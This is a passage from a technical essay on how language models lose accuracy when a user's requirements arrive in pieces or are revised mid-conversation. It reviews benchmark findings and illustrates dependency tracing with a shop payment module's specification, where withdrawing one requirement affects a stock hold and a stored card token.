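GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower in maths when details came late, but 19 points lower in web search. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because the tasks differ and these users held back fewer details. There were also only 50 software tasks, so a 4-point difference there is two tasks.

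Changed details did little harm in this test, where the user always replaced the old value with a new one. That is easier to follow than a withdrawal with no replacement. Zhang and colleagues found much larger losses in dialogues with many revisions, so the number of changes matters too. In the first row, GPT-5.5 got a fifth of its database tasks, which came from BIRD, wrong even when it had the whole request at once. Liu, Lin and colleagues also took their database tasks from BIRD, so some of the failures they found after a revision were probably ordinary mistakes in writing queries.

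Other recent work confirms that the problem remains. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that all five models it tested did worse when instructions arrived in pieces, with relatively large losses on database queries and tasks that involve calling other programs. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering. Even with document search, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. Training may reduce the loss. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) reports that models trained only on maths problems split into pieces also did well on other datasets.

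### Restating the current request

Keeping an up-to-date specification is one way to deal with scattered and revised instructions. Tack and colleagues tried a version of this by restating the full current request in every message. On database tasks in which the user switched task, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with an older model. In dialogues of medium difficulty, it scored 0.367 out of 1 without help and 0.549 when it received the correct final requirements at the end. It scored 0.778 when given the same tasks in a single message. Two tools that summarised or compressed the conversation scored only 0.354 and 0.392. A summary may keep both the old value and the new one, or keep a conclusion based on the old one.

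The remaining gap suggests that the old conversation distracts a model even when it has the right requirements. Starting the coding in a new session that contains only the current specification may therefore help. This recreates the single-message condition if the specification is correct. If the specification contains a misreading, the new session won't have the conversation that could have exposed it, which is another reason to quote the user's words next to each line.

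### Finding the lines that depend on a withdrawn one

Suppose the owner now says "Forget about trying for a day". If someone deletes only line 2 from the specification, other lines will remain that no longer have a reason to be there, and the links show which ones.

An inferred line may have more than one set of reasons, and it stands as long as every reason in at least one set still stands. To find out what a withdrawal affects, one removes the withdrawn line, checks the lines that cite it, then the lines that cite those, and continues until nothing else changes. Gotel and Finkelstein's list of traceability techniques already included truth maintenance networks, which record what each conclusion depends on.

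In the shop's specification, lines 4 and 5 depend on line 2. The stock settings and the payment company's manual haven't changed, but they were reasons to reserve goods and keep permission to charge cards only because the module was going to keep trying for a day. Line 6 also loses its purpose, because its ten-minute delay was there to carry out line 2. Lines 3 and 7 stand because they depend on line 1, though line 7 is still only an assumption.

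If the shop's terms separately promised to reserve goods for 24 hours after any payment problem, line 4 would have a second set of reasons and would stay in the specification. The same method works when a record changes. If the payment company allowed a checkout to stay open for two days, line 5 would lose its support even if the owner still wanted the module to try for a day.

The links to the work then show which code to reconsider: the stop timer, the stock hold, the stored card token and the delay setting. The token matters most because, if nobody removed it, the shop would keep permission to charge customers' cards for a purpose that no longer existed, and all the token's tests would still pass.

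Zhang and colleagues built a similar tool called StateForge. It keeps what the user stated separate from what the model concluded, and drops conclusions when the user withdraws the statements behind them. It raised the score on the medium-difficulty dialogues from 0.367 to 0.467. But in a later comparison with the same number of model calls, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment supports reminding a model of the current request, but it doesn't show that tracking dependencies adds anything. It also measured how well models completed tasks, not whether links helped a person review a specification.

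The method can find only the dependencies that somebody recorded. If the model had cited the manual as the source of line 5 but not of line 2, the stored card token would have stayed in the specification after the withdrawal. The owner may also still want a line whose original reason is gone, such as the one reserving goods for a day, so asking about the affected lines is safer than deleting them automatically. Here the owner would have to consider the stock hold, the card token and a new stopping time, but wouldn't need to reread all seven lines.
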